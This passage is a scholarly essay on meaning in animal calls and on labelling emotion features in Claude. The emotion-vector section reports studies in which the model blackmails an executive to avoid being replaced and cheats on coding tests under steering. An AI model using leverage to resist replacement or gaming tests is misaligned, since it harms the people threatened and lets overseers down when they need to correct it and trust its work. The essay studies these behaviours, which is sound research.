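The hens gave food calls before all three rewards, and more often than in either condition without a reward. They gave the most food calls before the dustbath. The calls also varied in pitch. Their strongest frequency averaged 412 Hz before the dustbath, 468 Hz before normal food and 487 Hz before mealworms, but only the difference between the dustbath and the mealworms was statistically significant.

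These findings rest on few calls. There were only 60 food calls, and one hen gave 24 of them. The team randomly discarded 16 of hers to stop her from dominating the results, which left 44 from 11 hens.

There are several ways to defend the label "food". The hens might have expected to find something to eat in the soil. McGrath and colleagues accept that hens could have wanted the tray for both food and dustbathing, but they point out that some started dustbathing at once, even though the tests took place in the morning, when chickens seldom dustbathe. Every reward sound might also have made the hens think of food, since they had all first learned to use the door by going through it for mealworms. Finally, the lower-pitched calls before the dustbath could be a separate call that the team grouped with food calls. If so, playing both versions to other hens should make them look for food only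 when they hear the higher-pitched one.

The earlier playbacks also used calls from males, and males may use the call more narrowly. But "food" now looks too specific as a label for the hens' call. McGrath and colleagues suggest "reward call" instead.

That label also fits better than "arousal". When no reward was coming, the hens gave long whines and harsh "gakel" calls, which other studies have linked to frustration. A frustrated hen is presumably aroused too, yet she makes a different sound. This argument is only suggestive, because nobody measured the hens' arousal in each condition.

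Whether something is a "reward" depends on both an outside object and an inner state. A tray of soil is an outside object, but it is a reward only to a hen that wants to dustbathe. The researchers had kept the hens from dustbathing for much longer than they had kept them from food, which may be why the dustbath drew the most calls. A follow-up could play the dustbath sound to hens that have just had a long dustbath. If they stop calling although the tray is the same, the call depends on what the hen wants and not on what is behind the door.

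### Emotion in the caller, information for the listener

Seyfarth and Cheney argued in 2003 that a call can be both emotional and referential. According to Wheeler and Fischer's account of the argument, emotion concerns how a caller comes to produce a signal, while reference concerns what a listener learns from it. A call may express only fear, but if only a few things cause that fear, a listener can learn from the call that one of them is nearby. The invented vervet, for example, called only when it was afraid, yet a snake was much more likely to be nearby when it called.

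Wheeler and Fischer go further, arguing that animals unable to understand that others have inner states can't take a call to mean "the caller is afraid". They can link the call only to things they can observe, such as snakes or what the caller does next. On this view, a call will rarely mean to a listener the emotion that produced it, even when the call correlates more closely with that emotion than with anything else.

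This settles part of the dispute. Listeners can, for example, get information about hawks from the squirrels' whistles even though urgency explains why squirrels whistle. But it doesn't settle what any given listener has learned. A squirrel that hears a whistle may expect a hawk, or may only expect that it needs to run. The argument also requires giving up the original idea of functional reference. Marler, Evans and Hauser allowed a call to be both emotional and referential, but they didn't count a purely emotional call as referential.

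### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of network features labelled with emotions. They looked for directions in the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

They started by having Claude write stories. For each emotion, it wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, making 205,200 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey desperation, say, through what a character did and thought. The researchers then ran the stories through the network and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards. The vector for an emotion $e$ was

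$v_e = (I - UU^{\top})(\bar{h}_e - \bar{h})$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over that emotion's stories and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all emotions. The columns of $U$ are the main directions in which activations vary across a set of emotionless dialogues, with enough directions included to cover half the variance. Multiplying by $I - UU^{\top}$ removes those directions from the vector.

These steps deal with several alternative explanations. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so subtracting the overall average removes the effect of topic, along with Claude's general storytelling style. Banning the emotion word makes it unlikely that the "desperate" vector merely detects the word "desperate". Removing the neutral directions takes out variation unrelated to emotion, although the main findings held without this step.

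The researchers also tested the vectors on new text. In large collections of ordinary documents, the passages that activated each vector most strongly fitted its label. The researchers then wrote 12 prompts that suggested an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had just died, and the vectors mostly matched the intended emotions. This is some evidence against a rival label such as "unpleasant", because sad, angry and frightening prompts are all unpleasant but activated different vectors. However, they used only one prompt for each emotion, much as Zuberbühler used only one recording of each predator.

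In another test, a user says they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. Anthropic's shorter article on the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

In a second version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, mainly in the later layers and just before Claude's reply. The user's tone was equally cheerful both times, so it can't explain the difference. Raising the dose is like moving a leopard closer. These prompts show that the vectors respond to how serious a situation is, but they can't distinguish "afraid" from "danger" or "medical emergency", since all three increase with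 the dose.

### Preferences and the valence rival

To see whether the vectors affect what Claude does, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, including formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people. From its choices across all 4,032 ordered pairs, they computed an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. They then measured how active each emotion vector was while Claude read about the activity.

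Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with an activity's score at 0.71, and activation of "hostile" at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read half of the activities raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, an emotion's original link to preference and its steering effect had a correlation of 0.85.

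This is good evidence that something in the vectors influences Claude's choices. It is weaker evidence for the individual labels, because bliss and hostility also differ in *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Suppose each emotion vector is the sum of a shared valence direction $g$ and a remainder specific to that emotion:

$v_e = a_e g + r_e$

If only $g$ affected preferences, emotions with a large positive $a_e$ would tend to have the strongest positive correlations with preference, and steering with them would tend to raise scores the most. The opposite would hold for emotions with a large negative $a_e$. Across the 35 vectors, the correlations would therefore match the steering effects much as they did, even if the remainders had no effect.

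The vectors do seem to share such a direction. The direction that accounts for the most variation among them, 26%, correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of *valence*, or pleasantness, for 45 of the emotions. The next accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of *arousal*, or intensity. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two smaller open models and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 with valence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the original design, again with 205,200 stories written by Claude, to a model that had not yet been further trained as a chatbot.

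Replications like these support the general layout of the emotions more than the individual labels. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the layout surprising, and they expect that much simpler programs for representing text might show it too. Reusing the same story design also can't reveal a flaw in the stories.

The steering strength is also a concern. For the preference tests, the researchers added vectors at half the average size of the activations, ten times the strength that produced large effects in their blackmail tests. A comparison at strengths the vectors reach on ordinary text would be more informative.

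### Desperation and blackmail

The blackmail tests give better evidence for specific labels. In a fictional company, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount of "calm" raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero.

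Valence and arousal together don't seem to be enough to explain how emotions affect blackmail, at least if their effects simply add up. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, though valence alone should give them opposite effects. Including arousal could explain this, since sadness and desperation are both unpleasant but sadness is less intense. But nervousness is also unpleasant and intense, and subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, while subtracting "desperate" reduced it. With "nervous" subtracted, Claude also wrote with more confidence and fewer moral doubts.

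The results for "angry" show why researchers need to read the transcripts as well as measure the rates. Increasing "angry" a little raised the blackmail rate, but increasing it further lowered the rate again. At the highest strength, Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail, so the rate fell even though the behaviour was hardly better.

Intensity remains a serious alternative explanation for some features labelled as emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters judged text from a model steered towards joy or anger. They easily told the pleasant text from the unpleasant, but the anger text was extremely profane and scored 2.4 out of 10 for coherence, against 8.5 for joy. The paper suggests that the anger direction encodes the intensity of negative feeling. Justifying the label "anger" would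 require evidence that, for example, disgust or terror produces something different.

The stories are another possible source of error. Although every emotion had the same topics, different things happen to desperate characters than to calm ones. Claude's desperate characters bounce rent cheques, lose jobs and pawn their belongings. The "desperate" vector most directly raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", so part of it may represent money trouble and deadlines. Both would be relevant to an assistant minutes from being replaced. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

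The vectors clearly carry information about the tone of Claude's reply, since their activity immediately before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity during it. But predicting emotional language can't be their only effect. In another experiment, Claude had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In some of the transcripts where it cheated, the writing was calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

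### An experiment to separate the labels

Zuberbühler's design would work here too. A researcher could write many prompts for each emotion, in mild and severe versions, and have people rate how unpleasant and how intense each situation is. The useful comparisons are those where the situation that better fits the emotion is the less unpleasant or intense one. For example, a creaking floorboard at night is mildly frightening, while the death of a child is devastating but, once it has happened, not mainly frightening. The "afraid" vector should be more active for the floorboard if it tracks fear, and more active for the death if it tracks unpleasantness or intensity.

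Steering could test the other half of the label. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) supplies some of the tools. It computes a general valence vector from the difference between pleasant and unpleasant passages, removes ten other components from it, and includes random directions for comparison. With a similar vector for arousal, a researcher could run these tests on "desperate":

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would support "desperate" |
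|---|---|---|
| Valence or arousal | Remove both directions from the vector and steer with the rest | Blackmail still rises, and by more than with what remains of "afraid" or "angry" |
| Money trouble and deadlines | Make a new vector from stories with identical events, in which only the character's reaction differs | The new vector has the same effects |
| Emotional wording | Remove the part of the vector that directly makes emotional words more likely | Cheating still rises |

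In each test, the altered vector should have the same length as the original, since a shorter one might fail only because it is weaker. Testing a random vector of that length would show how much any disturbance raises the rate of blackmail.

### Whose emotion?

Even if "afraid" passed every test, the label would be ambiguous. With an alarm call, fear is the inner state and the leopard is the outside object. An emotion vector might represent fear felt by someone in the text, which is outside the network, or it might be an inner state of the network that works in some ways as fear does in an animal.

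The evidence for the first reading is fairly strong. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors were active for users, fictional characters and the assistant that Claude plays. In conversations, the network had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly separate set for the other party's, but neither set was specific to the assistant. The researchers can't rule out that their method missed a set that was.

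They also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that would persist while a character talked about something else. A probe trained on dialogues identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the character was hiding it, compared with about 7% by chance. But the probe was barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues and did not count it as a discovery.

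They conclude that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour, but they take no position on whether it feels anything. They still call the result "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with the emotion and are produced by these representations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts the experimental findings but argues that they are evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) asks whether the dimension labelled valence plays the role of valence. The dimension's correlation with human ratings can't show that it does. The preference experiments are more relevant, because making an animal seek or avoid things is a large part of what valence does.

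Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to "functional emotions" more directly. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation in light of what matters to the individual and reorganising how the individual deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions. In their view, Claude shows some of the first function, but its vectors only change what it writes, as any other information in the prompt would. They also point out that the brain activity accompanying an emotion varies greatly between people and occasions, so one consistent vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than the emotion.

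The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks. Averaging activations over 1,200 stories always produces a single vector, however much they vary from one story to the next, so the vector's existence doesn't show that the network represents fear the same way each time. Measuring that variation would allow a fairer comparison with the brain studies.

The argument about reorganisation is better, but Goldenberg and Gross go too far when they say that the network's attention doesn't narrow. A language model uses its current activations to calculate how much to draw on each earlier token, so adding a vector can change those amounts. A researcher could add the "afraid" vector while Claude reads a long document and measure whether it draws more on the threatening passages, and whether the change lasts after the steering stops. If both happened, the vector would be doing some of what Goldenberg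 and Gross require of an emotion, in addition to representing one.

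## Reflex or retrieved information

A tap below the kneecap makes the lower leg kick. The response is reliable and specific, but nobody thinks the tap stands for anything. Alarm calls could work much the same way. A hen that crouches at an aerial alarm may expect a hawk, or the sound may simply make her crouch. Either way, the call meets the perception criterion. Steering raises the same doubt. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often. This shows that the vector pushes the later layers towards cheating, but not that those layers use it as information about anything.

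### Sound that acts on the listener

In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) make the fullest case for explaining calls this way. They define signalling as using a specialised trait or behaviour to influence another animal. The other animal doesn't have to benefit from the signal or learn anything from it.

Túngara frogs are a clear example. Males make a "whine" and sometimes add a "chuck", which attracts females more strongly. Adding a chuck also attracts females of related species whose own males never make the sound, so those females can't have learned that chucks go with better mates. More likely, part of the frogs' inner ear was already sensitive to the chuck's pitch, and male túngara frogs evolved a sound that exploits this sensitivity.

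For alarm calls, the account has three steps. First, many primate alarms are short, start abruptly and are noisy or change sharply in pitch. Short nerve pathways carry such sounds from the ear to parts of the brainstem that control arousal, so the listener turns towards the sound and gets ready to move. Even infants with little experience startle. Second, the same circuits connect to brain areas involved in emotion and memory, which probably helps a startled infant remember what happened next. Third, if different predators set off different calls, the infant can learn a separate response to each call from the reactions of other monkeys.

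The development of young vervets fits this account. They give recognisable alarms at roughly the right kinds of animal before they know how to respond to alarms. On hearing one, they may freeze, run to their mothers or do something that puts them in more danger. They acquire the adult responses gradually over their first year. The account can therefore explain how a young vervet comes to behave just like the adults at Amboseli without assuming that the call stands for a leopard.

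Owren and colleagues accept that calls correlate with events and that listeners use all their intelligence to learn what follows a call. They object to the idea that callers encode information and listeners decode it. In *Animal Signals Carry Information Without Encoding It*, Scarantino agrees with them about encoding but disagrees about information, arguing that a signal can carry information that nobody put into it.

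The behaviour of adult vervets is harder to explain as a reflex. Seyfarth and Cheney (2003), in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, point out that the response to an eagle alarm depends on where the listener is. A vervet on the ground looks up or runs into a bush, one in a tree may run down and into a bush, and one already in a bush typically does nothing. A single reflex can't produce all of these responses. Conditioning could if vervets learned a separate response for each place, but they would then have to learn another for every new place. If the monkey instead learns from the call that an eagle is near, it can use what it already knows about eagles to choose a response. The predictions of the two explanations differ most clearly for a monkey that hears the alarm somewhere it has never heard one before.

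Baboon grunts raise a similar problem. After a fight, the winner sometimes grunts at the loser. When Seyfarth and Cheney played the winner's grunt to the loser, she became more willing to approach the winner and to let the winner approach her. The grunt of a dominant female who hadn't been in the fight had no such effect. If grunts simply calmed the listener, either female's grunt should have had this effect.

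### Prime and probe

In habituation experiments, researchers play an animal one call until it stops reacting, then test whether it reacts to a different one. To study meaning, they choose calls that sound different but occur in similar circumstances. Vervets, for example, have two calls for encounters with other groups, "wrrs" and "chutters". Seyfarth and Cheney found that vervets who had got used to one of these calls from a particular monkey also reacted weakly to the other from the same monkey. Getting used to leopard alarms did not weaken their reactions to eagle alarms. Some researchers hoped to map a species' whole vocabulary this way, with synonyms close together and unrelated calls far apart, but few calls turned out to be specific enough.

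Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, adapted the method for wild Diana monkeys. They played one sound (the *prime*), waited five minutes and played a second (the *probe*), instead of repeating a sound until the monkeys lost interest. Female Diana monkeys call a lot when they first hear an eagle shriek or a leopard growl, but very little if they hear it again from the same place. By then their calls have already warned both the group and the predator, and more calling might attract chimpanzees, which also hunt these monkeys.

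Zuberbühler (2005), in *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage*, sets out the design and results for trials that ended with an eagle:

| Prime | Probe | Do they sound alike? | Same predator? | Females' eagle alarms at the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle shrieks | Eagle shrieks | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Male's eagle alarms | Eagle shrieks | No | Yes | Few |
| Male's leopard alarms | Eagle shrieks | No | No | Many |

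The second row looks like the first. If the monkeys had only got used to a sound, the second row should look like the third, because the shrieks were new in both.

The design also works with calls from another species. Campbell's monkeys often travel with Diana monkeys and have their own alarm calls for eagles and leopards. Zuberbühler used these calls as primes in *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates* (2000). Each Diana group heard a given pair of sounds only once.

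| Probe | Groups with a matching prime | Groups with a non-matching prime | Chance that a non-matching group called more | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle shrieks | 12 | 7 | 75% | p < 0.05 |
| Leopard growls | 11 | 12 | 80% | p < 0.03 |

The percentages follow from the published test statistics. They compare one group picked at random from each condition, so 50% would mean no difference. The effects are fairly large, but the evidence for eagles is weak. Zuberbühler used one-tailed tests, which is reasonable because he had predicted the direction, but a two-tailed test would give about p = 0.08 for the eagle result. He also had only one recording of each predator.

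These results are hard to explain as a simple reflex in which a shriek sets off eagle alarms, because the shriek was just as loud and new after either prime. General tiredness doesn't explain the silence either, because groups that had just called in response to a leopard alarm still responded strongly to an eagle's shriek.

But the females also responded to the primes, answering a male's eagle alarm with their own eagle alarms and his leopard alarm with their own leopard alarms. So in the matching trials, but not in the non-matching ones, the females had already given the response that the researchers were about to measure. Perhaps the eagle-alarm response itself had weakened with use, regardless of what triggered it. This is a version of an idea that Seyfarth and Cheney trace to work by Thompson in 1995, that two sounds become equivalent for an animal when both lead to the same response.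 They acknowledged in 2003 that no experiment on calling had clearly separated this explanation from one based on stored information.

Moving the loudspeaker between the prime and the probe might show whether the monkeys are responding by reflex or retrieving information about an eagle. In Zuberbühler's trials, both sounds came from the same place. Suppose the eagle alarm came from north of the group and the shrieks, five minutes later, from well to the south. If the alarm had only worn down a reflex, the response to the shrieks should still be weak. If the monkeys were keeping track of an eagle, they should call again, because the eagle has moved or there is a second one.

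Another experiment avoids the problem of responses weakening with repetition. When there is no immediate danger, such as after a tree falls, male Campbell's monkeys often make two low "booms" about half a minute before their alarms. Zuberbühler played Campbell's alarms to Diana monkeys with and without recorded booms 25 seconds earlier, using seven or nine groups in each condition. Female Diana monkeys gave significantly fewer alarms when the booms came first. Booms alone had no noticeable effect on their calling, so there was no response to the booms that repetition could have weakened.

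Conditioning theory can explain this too. Rats can learn that a tone signals a shock unless a light comes on first, and Diana monkeys could likewise learn that a Campbell's monkey's alarm call matters unless booms precede it.

### Hens that had already found corn

In 2007 Evans and Evans published a similar test with hens, which usually search the ground when they hear a food call. In half of the trials, the researchers let the hen find some corn a few minutes before the call. According to Science News Explores' *Chicken talk*, she found three kernels, enough to show that food was around but not enough to fill her up. United Press International (2006) reported that the study tested 17 birds.

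Hens that hadn't found corn searched the ground for an average of 7.5 seconds after the call, and those that had found some searched for less than three, according to a news account on Valdez's blog (2007). The researchers also played ground alarms, the acoustically similar control from their earlier work, and finding corn did not change how the hens responded to them.

Finding three kernels of corn beforehand changed how hens responded to the food call, which shouldn't have happened if the call simply triggered a reflex. Evans and Evans concluded that the call makes a hen retrieve information about food, and that she doesn't search if she already has that information.

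The control is weaker than it looks. It shows that the corn didn't change the hens' reactions to calls in general. But in the earlier experiments, hens looked down after food calls and not after ground alarms. If they also hardly searched after ground alarms this time, the corn had little searching to reduce.

The main result has another possible explanation. A male often keeps calling while a hen eats what he has found, and searching for more then rarely turns anything up, so she could learn to search when she hears the call unless she has just found food. The exception would be a learned habit, like the Diana monkeys' possible rule about booms. One way to test this would be to let a hen find corn in one pen, move her to another and then play the call. She should search if she takes the call to mean that there is food *here*, because she hasn't yet found any in the new pen, but not if she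 has only learned not to search after eating.

### Two kinds of conditioning

"Conditioning" covers two theories, and only the older one conflicts with the idea that listeners retrieve information. In that theory, learning links a stimulus directly to a response. In the other, an animal learns that one event predicts another, and its response depends on what it expects. Seyfarth and Cheney describe an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla (1985) that distinguishes the two. Rats learned to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sucrose. When the researchers then made the pellets less attractive, the rats pressed the lever less but kept pulling the chain. Devaluing the sucrose had the opposite effect. A direct link between the lever and pressing includes no information about the pellet, so the rats must have stored something about which action led to which reward.

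Rats can also combine two things they learned separately. If a tone has come before a light, and the light later comes before a shock, they fear the tone, even though the tone and the shock have never occurred together. A listener could connect a call to an eagle in the same way. So a conditioning theorist who explains the Diana monkeys' behavior by learned links between events has accepted most of what Zuberbühler claimed. The remaining alternative is that the sound triggers the response directly, and the best evidence against it is listeners responding to the call in a way they never have before.

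Shorland, Genty and colleagues (2022), in *Bonobos assign meaning to food calls based on caller food preferences*, studied bonobos in a French zoo. They trained one male to prefer blue chow and another to prefer pink, and let the rest of the group watch the two choose. The group also learned that blue chow was always in one trough and pink in another, four metres away. The researchers then played food calls from a loudspeaker midway between the troughs. After a trained male's calls, listeners significantly favoured the predicted trough when they searched, but after an untrained bonobo's calls they favoured neither. The calls had been recorded during meals of ordinary brown chow, so they couldn't have indicated a colour themselves. To choose the predicted trough, a listener had to connect the voice with the caller, the caller with a colour and the colour with a place. Conditioning could explain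 each of these links, but the call itself didn't trigger a fixed response.

Suzuki attracted Japanese tits with "jar" calls, which they give only for snakes, and then moved a stick like a snake. According to the summary in *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls...* (Lahiff, Clay and colleagues, 2025), the birds approached the stick after jar calls but not after other calls, and they ignored a stick that swung in an unsnakelike way. This suggests that the call made them look for a snake. But the call and the stick may each have made approaching only a little more likely, and the birds may have needed both.

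Lahiff and colleagues worked with Kanzi, a bonobo who had used printed symbols with people for four decades. He heard a recorded bonobo call and then chose one of three symbols on a touchscreen. After alarm calls, he chose "snake" more often than the 33% expected by chance, and in other trials he did the same with "scare". He didn't match food calls to "food" or "surprise". Touching a symbol isn't a natural response to an alarm, so an existing link between the call and that response can't explain his choices. But the wrong options were things that didn't frighten him, such as balloons, keys and tickling, so he could have succeeded by choosing whichever symbol stood for something frightening, without thinking of a snake. A choice between "snake" and another frightening thing would have been a better test of whether the call meant "snake" to him.

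### The equivalence test

A network's later layers have fixed weights, so in one sense they always react automatically. Owren and colleagues' account also fits steering well, since adding a vector pushes the activations in some direction. But fixed weights don't imply a fixed response to each feature, because the response also depends on the other activations. Researchers can therefore adapt both kinds of animal experiment to networks.

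Following Zuberbühler's design, a researcher could test whether different expressions of the same content are interchangeable for a model's later layers. An earthquake can appear in a text as "earthquake", as "tremblement de terre" or as a description of swaying lamps and cracked plaster, and some models also accept photographs as input. Finding the same feature active each time only shows what triggers it, so the researcher also has to swap the activations and look at the output.

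Let $D_{\text{wording}}$ be the average change in the output when a researcher replaces the activations for one expression with those for another expression of the same content. Let $D_{\text{content}}$ be the average change when the wording stays as similar as possible and the content differs, as in "a flood hit the town" and "an earthquake hit the town". Then

$E = 1 - \dfrac{D_{\text{wording}}}{D_{\text{content}}}$

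is close to 1 if the expressions are interchangeable and close to 0 if changing the wording matters as much as changing the content. The output should be the answer to a question such as "Is it safe to use the lift?", with the answer limited to yes or no. Otherwise activations from a French text might make the model answer in French, and that would count as a change.

Work on languages has come close to this test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found some features that were active in all three languages and others that were specific to one. When they replaced the shared features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features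 for "synonym", it gave a word meaning something like "little", again in the right language.

The features for "hot" led to three different words in three languages, so they can't simply have been an instruction to produce one of them. This also helps with the network's version of the worn-down response, in which two wordings would seem interchangeable only because both make the model say the same word, and the shared feature would mean "say 'big'". A wider range of questions would make the evidence stronger, because a word's opposite is a small part of what a speaker knows about it.

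Clément Dumas, Chris Wendler and colleagues ran a more direct swap in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), using models that translated single words. Copying activations from one translation prompt into another could change either the concept or the output language while leaving the other unchanged. When they averaged a concept's activations over several languages and put the average into the network, the models translated slightly better. If each language had its own unrelated code for the concept, the average should have been hard for later layers to use.

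These experiments are evidence that some network representations are about more than particular words. They don't settle which content the representations have, because a good translation preserves nearly everything about a text except its wording. An English news report about an earthquake and its French translation are both also about a disaster, and both read like news reports. To defend the label "earthquakes", a researcher needs texts that have little in common except the earthquake, such as a news report, a diary entry and a seismologist's table of figures. Images would help for the same reason. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. This result shows what triggers the feature. The equivalence test would also put the activations from a picture into a run on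 text.

### The redundancy test

The results with hens suggest a second test. If later layers use a feature as information that an earthquake has happened, adding the feature should have less effect when the prompt has already mentioned an earthquake. No published study appears to have used this test to check a feature's label.

The obvious way to run it is to add the feature to a soup recipe and to a report about an earthquake, then compare how much the probability of earthquake-related text rises. That comparison can mislead. Suppose the feature simply multiplies the odds of such text by 20, whatever the prompt says:

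| Probability before steering | Probability after steering | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 16 points |
| 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| 90% | 99.4% | 9 points |

The push is the same in every row, but the rise is smaller at 90% than at 1%, so the feature would seem to pass, while at 50% it would seem to fail badly. Measuring the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) removes this problem because a constant push then produces a constant change.

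Networks also rescale their activations before each layer reads them, so one prompt may be harder to steer than another for reasons unrelated to content. Zuberbühler's design deals with this by crossing two predators with two alarms, and a researcher can do the same with earthquakes and floods. Let $s(f, P)$ be the change in log-odds of text that suits feature $f$ when the researcher adds $f$ to prompt $P$. With $q$ for the earthquake feature, $w$ for the flood feature, and $Q$ and $W$ for prompts that describe an earthquake and a flood, the measure is

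$R = \big[s(q, W) - s(q, Q)\big] + \big[s(w, Q) - s(w, W)\big]$

$R$ is positive if each feature has less effect when the prompt already supplies that feature's content. Fixed differences in how hard the two prompts are to steer, or in how strong the two features are, cancel out.

The test needs three further precautions. First, the researcher has to add a fixed amount of the feature rather than set it to a fixed value, because setting a feature to a value it already has changes nothing, and the feature would pass automatically. Second, the prompts should convey the earthquake and the flood without using the words whose probability the researcher measures, because a model may avoid a word it has just used. Third, a feature's effect may have a ceiling, whatever the feature is about, so the researcher should repeat the test with smaller amounts.

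A clearly positive result would be good evidence for a label, but a result near zero would be hard to interpret, because independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. Someone who has read about an earthquake and then hears about it from an unconnected witness should gain as much confidence, in log-odds, as if the witness had come first. Later layers would therefore show no reduction if they treated the added feature as independent evidence, and they would also show none if the feature simply pushed them.

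Eric Bigelow and colleagues found something like this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the most relevant existing work. They combined steering with prompts that contained different numbers of examples of a behaviour, and the effects of the examples and the steering roughly added up in log-odds. They weren't testing labels, and they didn't cross two contents as the redundancy test requires. But if features for topics behave the same way, many accurate labels will fail the test.

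The hens' searching might not have distinguished these possibilities either. A hen that has just found corn may become more certain that there is food when she hears the call, but still have no reason to look for it. Her behaviour depends on how useful the information is to her as well as on how much she has received. A closer equivalent for a network would be a task in which it can request a fact before answering. For example, a coding agent might be able to open a file or reply immediately. If adding a feature for "this file contains a bug" makes the agent open the file only when it hasn't already seen the bug, its response resembles the hen's. If the agent opens the file equally often either way, the feature may simply make it open files.

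## Error and the choice between rival labels

Suppose the feature labelled "this file contains a bug" becomes active on a file that has odd formatting but no bug. A researcher can say either that the network made a mistake or that the feature means "bug or odd formatting" and the network was right. Any false alarm can be reinterpreted this way. If infant vervets give eagle alarms to falling leaves, we can widen the label to "eagle or leaf" and count those alarms as correct.

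If we widen a label to cover everything that causes a call or an activation, then no call or activation can be an error. We could no longer say that a young vervet gets better at recognising eagles, or that a model has a fact wrong, because whatever caused the apparent mistake would be part of the meaning. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state represents something only if it can *misrepresent* it, by indicating that it is there when it isn't. Anyone who calls an activation an error has already chosen one label over another, and needs a reason for that choice.

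### Mistaken, deceptive and disbelieved calls

The best reason to call the infants' alarms mistakes is how they change with age. Fischer points out that juveniles give eagle alarms to various birds of prey, while adults give them almost only to the martial eagle, the most dangerous one. Adults ignore doves and leaves, so the infants can't have copied those alarms from adults. "Eagle or leaf" describes an infant's calls more accurately than "eagle" does, but it gives no reason to expect that the infant will stop calling at leaves and keep calling at eagles.

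Other cases are harder to judge. Fischer describes an experiment in which researchers flew a drone over West African green monkeys, close relatives of vervets. The monkeys gave calls that closely resembled vervets' eagle alarms, and some ran for cover. They were wrong if the call means "eagle", wrong only because the drone was harmless if it means "danger above", and right if it means "strange thing in the air". The same monkeys had largely ignored a model eagle perched in a tree, which doesn't favour "eagle".

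A signal can also be false without anybody intending to deceive. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* gives the example of male cicadas infected with a fungus. They flick their wings as females do to invite mating, which attracts other males and spreads the infection.

Fork-tailed drongos, a species of African bird, come closer to lying. They give real alarms when they see a predator, and other species run for cover. They also give false alarms when a nearby animal has found something good to eat, then take what it drops. Flower et al. (2014) followed 64 drongos in the Kalahari Desert, where stolen food makes up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. The population used 51 types of call in false alarms, 45 of them imitations of other species.

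Varying their alarm calls helps the drongos. In one experiment, 22 pied babblers each heard series of three alarms, 20 minutes apart. The babblers took less time to return to their food after the third alarm when all three were the same type, but not when the third was different. Wild drongos that tried to rob the same target again changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed.

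The trick works only because babblers respond to the call as they would to a predator alarm. If we widened its meaning to "predator, or a drongo wants your food", the drongo would be telling the truth, and we could not explain why the babbler runs away from its meal.

False calls can outnumber true ones, as in Siberian jays. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, report that neighbouring jays intrude and give the perched-hawk alarm when there is no hawk, to get at food. Observers recorded these false alarms about every fifth day, while a jay meets a perched hawk about once every eight and a half months, which makes roughly 50 false alarms for each hawk. If a call meant whatever most often accompanied it, this one would mean that a neighbour is after food.

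Cunha and Griesser played hawk alarms to breeding jays that were feeding alone. On average, the birds left after 0.3 seconds if the caller had lived in their group two to five years earlier, and after 9.2 seconds if it was a stranger. In a second experiment, jays left no faster when the caller was a neighbour than when it was a stranger. The first experiment had only 12 birds, but the difference was large.

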